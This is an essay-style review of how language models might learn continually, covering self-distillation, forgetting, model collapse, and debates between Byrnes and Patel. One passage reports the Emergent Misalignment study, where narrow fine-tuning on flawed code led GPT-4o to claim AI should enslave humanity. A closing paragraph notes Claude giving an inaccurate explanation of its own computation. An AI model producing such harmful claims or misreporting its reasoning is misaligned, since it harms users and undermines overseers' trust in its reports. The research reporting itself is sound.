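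In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with a text in its context, so it can't teach anything the model doesn't understand from that context. A model with 3 billion weights was such a poor teacher that ordinary fine-tuning worked better. Self-distillation beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty training a model that answers immediately to reason first, and they say the method struggles with such fundamental shifts. It seems well suited to endosystemic novelty but poorly suited to diasystemic novelty, which involves system-wide change.

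### Forgetting, collapse and unwanted change

Training a model on a new skill can erase old ones because all its skills share the same weights. When a model trains on medical questions, the loss measures only its medical answers, so the weights can change in ways that worsen its chemistry answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then on using tools, then on medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three.

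Fine-tuning can damage the skill it is supposed to teach. Training the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning made its own answers about 29% shorter and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

The difference probably arises because a model's own answers are already fairly probable to it, so learning from them takes smaller changes. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that learned from corrections to its own programs forgot less than one that imitated the informed copy's solutions, which supports this explanation. Training is slower, however, because the model has to write answers throughout. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, it took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and they still saw some forgetting.

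A different danger appears when models train on text written by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

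Rare things disappear first. Suppose an idea appears in 1% of passages, and each generation passes on 100 passages. The chance that none of them contains the idea is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and once it is gone, later generations can't get it back from that text. This would be especially bad for new findings, which are rare by nature.

But Shumailov and colleagues mostly threw away the old data at each step, and developers don't have to do that. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), added each generation's text to everything that came before, and the models did not collapse. They also worked out a simple case, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *E*, then after *n* generations the error is

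*E* · *n* when new data replace the old, and *E* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when they are added

After ten generations the first is 10*E* and the second is about 1.55*E*. The second never exceeds 1.65*E*, so collapse is avoidable. A proof checker also helps by keeping false results out of the training data, but it doesn't preserve variety, so a model could go on producing valid proofs that all use the same few techniques.

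Narrow training can also cause unwanted changes across a whole system. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. This didn't happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security. The training text contained no instruction to change the model's character, so this is some of the clearest evidence that small lessons can add up to a system-wide change.

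### Whether understanding can pile up

The methods so far add facts, habits and modest skills, but a scientist's understanding grows for decades, with each new concept resting on earlier ones. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that language models can build understanding this way. He starts with the narrow case of a model with frozen weights that learns to imitate another program while that program is learning a game. To keep up the imitation, the frozen model would have to reproduce, in its temporary signals, the effect of millions of changes to the other program's weights. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, so the model could imitate a person as they were before or after a month of study, but not the learning in between.

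Byrnes makes the same point about reading with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is trained on text that never mentions linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, so the model would have to construct the whole chain of concepts within the fixed number of layers that each token passes through. It would then have to do this again for the next token, because its weights have not changed. A student's brain does change as she reads the same book, and after a few weeks she can easily understand sentences that were gibberish to her at first.

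One commenter replied that a model's own writing gets around this, because the model can put what its last layer computes into words, which the first layer takes as input at the next step. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations and that the model's notes only make it longer. The commenter's best response was that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to notice when one has failed, though he agreed that current models are bad at this.

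Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Talkie-1930 has trouble with Python, as Byrnes would expect, but it is a small model. Larger models did fairly well at translating Kalamang from a book, though they had already been trained on many other languages and so had most of the concepts they needed.

In the comments, Byrnes makes the stronger claim that a closed system of language models can't invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights, even by self-distillation. Self-distillation would have nothing to pass on if models couldn't understand a new field in context, but it might not need to pass on the whole field at once. A model could work out matrices in context, train on what it had understood, and start on eigenvectors with matrices already in its weights. Each round would need only a short chain of new concepts. Abdulsalam and colleagues'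 model did something like this on a tiny scale when it built merged rules out of rules it had merged before. Another commenter proposed such a cycle, and Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the program running the training, not from imitation. That is a fair defense of the narrower claim about imitation, but it leaves the stronger claim open. When someone asked why the cycle couldn't work, given a recent success in mathematics, Byrnes said that time would tell, but pointed out that the success had relied on a proof checker, which human mathematicians had long done without.

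Patel started from a similar view and has moved further. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wondered why companies were paying to teach models one skill at a time, such as using Excel, if a system that could learn on the job like a person was really so close.

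By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, though, he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He expects AI systems to solve this by doing AI research, where progress is easy to measure. One possible measure is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu objected that finding a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that several good ones already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on.

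Inventing a better way to learn may itself take a new concept. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this but thinks AI research needs such discoveries less than mathematics does. He argues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, combined ideas that researchers already had, and that someone could have found it two years earlier. Byrnes also expects somebody to invent true continual learning sooner or later. The two mainly differ over whether language models can invent it, which depends on whether it can be built from existing ideas, as the transformer was, or needs new concepts, as linear algebra did.

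### When models read what models wrote

A finding can also reach a later model's weights through publication, when an AI system proves something, the result goes online, and the next model trains on it. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that a series of models, such as the successive versions of ChatGPT, already learns continually in this sense, in large steps from one release to the next. A person or a model can learn the result much sooner by reading it directly, as Alpöge and Claude did with OpenAI's version of Stepanov's method.

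This loop joins the two routes in Benson-Tilsen's guess, because the first model creates the idea and the next one reads it. The second model has gained its understanding from a text, but if we treat the whole series of models as one growing system, that system has created the idea and used the internet as its memory. The longer the loop runs, the fewer of the ideas that models gain by reading will have come from people.

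However, a later model may not get much of the idea. An ordinary paper states the main idea and explains why it works. The Riemann proof came as code, and a proof of that kind doesn't have to mark the few steps that matter. A model could still use the theorem without understanding the proof, as a programmer uses a library (Benson-Tilsen's example of parasystemic novelty). It could also train on the lines as data and pick up habits of proof that nobody has stated, much as it picks up grammar. But it couldn't read the idea, because nobody has written it down.

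Mathematicians have the same problem. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers can't replace understanding, because people without it can't tell what they need to ask next. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, calls problem solving a proxy for more valuable goals and says it worked well as a proxy only while proofs were scarce. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and expects that all mathematicians will soon feel unable to keep up. If he is right, mathematicians will explain a shrinking share of what AI finds, and later models will have fewer explanations to learn from.

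AI systems could write the explanations themselves, but these may be inaccurate. Claude gave a clear account of carrying the one when it had not done so, and Bastounis and colleagues found a written proof that didn't match the checked one. A proof checker can't catch such mismatches because it examines only the proof. Researchers could test an explanation by giving it to one copy of a model that has never seen the proof, and giving a second copy only the theorem. If the first copy solves more of the neighboring problems, it has gained some of the understanding from the explanation.
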